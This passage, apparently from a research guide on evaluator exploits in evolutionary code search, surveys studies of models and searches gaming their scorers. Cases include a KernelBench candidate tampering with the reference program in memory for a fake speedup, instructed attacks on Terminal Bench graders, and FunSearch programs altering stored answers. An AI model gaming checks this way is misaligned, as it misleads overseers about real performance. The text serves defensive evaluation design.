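Neither collection can show how often patches last. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues also chose their 26 for being surprising. A search that never produced an exploit, or produced no more after one routine fix, is unlikely to appear in either collection, so both probably make exploits look more common and more persistent than they are.

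Published papers make repair look easier than it is because they leave out failed patches and abandoned projects. Lehman and colleagues note that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others. Even GenProg's reported success needs some caution, since Qi and colleagues later found that most of its published patches were wrong.

#### Repeated attacks on patched evaluators

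Experiments that attack an evaluator before and after repair give better evidence. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested 133 attacks based on 15 published strategies. The attacks' success rate fell from 62% to 0% by the eighth round of patching and stayed there. But a model searching for new exploits kept finding them through all 14 rounds. In one exploit, a candidate located the reference program in memory and made it do extra work before each timing, which gave the candidate an apparent speedup of 93,862 times.

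The final evaluator also stopped all 49 attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro made without hints. By the calculation used for planted exploits, 49 independent failures are still compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. At that rate, an evolutionary search that makes thousands of attempts would soon find an exploit.

Patching worked less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks for agents. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, while the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so a patch for one task helps them all, but most Terminal Bench tasks need their own checks.

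Zeng and colleagues got better results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks by first separating the scorer from the agent and then patching repeatedly. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs, and the table shows how Claude Opus 5 performed afterward.

| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks without hints | Successful attacks with the scoring code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
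| Scorer separated from agent | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair clearly worked better than a single repair, probably because some weaknesses appear only after a patch has blocked an easier exploit. Even after repeated repair, an attacker who could read the scoring code succeeded more than half the time. These attackers had instructions to cheat, so their success rates don't predict how often an ordinary search would cheat, but they do show that exploits remained after many rounds of patching.

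Some faults cannot be patched. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no check there can determine whether the agent overwrote the file first.

### When patches keep failing

A designer should consider a different approach when two corrections to the same measure have failed, when corrections start to reject programs that don't exploit the measure, or when the evaluator can't detect the property that matters.

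#### Changing what the program controls

The most direct alternative is to remove the abilities that the exploits depend on. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a neural network. The evolving program may change any of the code, but at run time the evaluator replaces the program's training data, test data and error formula with its own. The best evolved program still improved on the previous record, reaching about the same error in 172.7 seconds instead of 175.2.

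This approach works when the designer can separate the dangerous capability from the useful one, but it rules out some legitimate solutions. For example, this search can't use a better error formula, even if it would make training faster. Redesigning the program's interface may also stop old archive programs from running.

#### Selecting partly for novelty

Novelty search rewards a program for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer describes each program's behaviour b(p) as a list of numbers, such as how many tokens it keeps from each part of a text. The novelty of a program is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive, b_1 to b_k:

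n(p) = (1/k) Σ distance(b(p), b_j)

The search can then select on (1 − w)·fitness + w·novelty, where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 100 and w is 0.4. An exploit with a fitness of 95 and many copies in the archive has a novelty near 0, so it scores about 57. A legitimate program with a fitness of 70 and a novelty of 50 scores 62. But the first copy of the exploit, with a novelty of perhaps 100, would have scored 97. Rewarding novelty can stop an exploit from taking over, but it doesn't stop the search from finding one and may even help it do so.

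It is most useful when good solutions depend on intermediate steps that score badly. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved the ability to test whether two numbers were equal. In two cases, a mutation that halved an organism's fitness made the later success possible. A search that keeps only high scorers would probably discard such steps.

Rewarding novelty leads to extra evaluations of strange but useless programs and adds a second measure that the search can exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for each screen that differed enough from earlier ones. It left the first room, then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Requiring a larger difference between screens solved the problem.

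#### Putting a person in the loop

A person can choose the parents when a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define. At 30 seconds per candidate, judging 400 candidates takes a little over three hours, and judging 10,000 takes about 83 hours. For large searches, the score can produce a shortlist, and a person can pick the best candidates from it to start the next run. Sims suggested this for his creatures because watching every trial would have required too much patience.

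Human evaluators can be fooled too. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared short videos of a robot hand learning to grasp objects. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A person evaluating results therefore needs more than one view of them and, for software, should run the program instead of only reading its description.

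#### Using a proof or an exact checker

An exact checker decides whether an output is correct without comparing it with a reference. For a sorting program, it checks that the output is in order and contains each number as often as the input does. This rules out false passes on the tested inputs, but only a proof covers every possible input.

FunSearch had an exact checker for the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points lie on a line exactly when their values in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. Any two points determine the third, so the checker only has to go through each pair in the set and confirm that the third point isn't also there. For 512 points, this means 130,816 checks, which take a computer well under a second.

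The code around an exact checker still needs protection. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that programs had tried many exploits. Some returned complex numbers where the scorer expected real ones. In another case, the search found the correct answer in memory and changed it to make the task easier.

An exact checker works only if the designer can define the task precisely, and if the definition is wrong, the results will be wrong but look certain. Proving a large program correct can also take more work than writing it. Because a yes-or-no answer doesn't guide the search, the designer can keep using the similarity score to choose parents and accept a final program only if it passes the exact checker. Exploiting the similarity score can then waste computing time but can't produce a false success.

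### What to disclose

A report on an evolved program should let readers see which evaluator produced each score and what went wrong along the way. For the family tree above, the record could look like this:

```
Evaluator:        version 2 for every reported score
Exploits found:   one kind (keeps every token), in programs 3, 4 and 8
Withdrawn scores: 95, 95 and 96, all from version 1
Reported result:  program 7, score 74
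Repairs:          exact token count; exploit added to null candidates
Checks:           all 8 programs rescored; source code searched;
                  program 7 rerun on new texts with a second evaluator
Runs:             1 started, 1 finished
```

The withdrawn scores matter because other people may already have quoted them. Poudel and colleagues printed the false scores next to the corrected ones and explained why they reported an earlier program from their long run, so readers can judge the correction. Sakana's corrected figures didn't show how many of the original speedups were false.

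The report should also list failed corrections. If Ofria had described only his final method of tracking copying rates, other researchers might have repeated the two safeguards that his organisms evaded. The report should also give the number of unfinished runs, since one good result means less if several other runs failed.

Publishing the exploits and both versions of the evaluator lets others repeat the checks, but it may also help people cheat on the same benchmark. Zhong and colleagues considered this risk low and released their attacks together with the patched evaluators. If a benchmark is still in use, its designer can reduce the risk by fixing it before publishing the details of the exploits.
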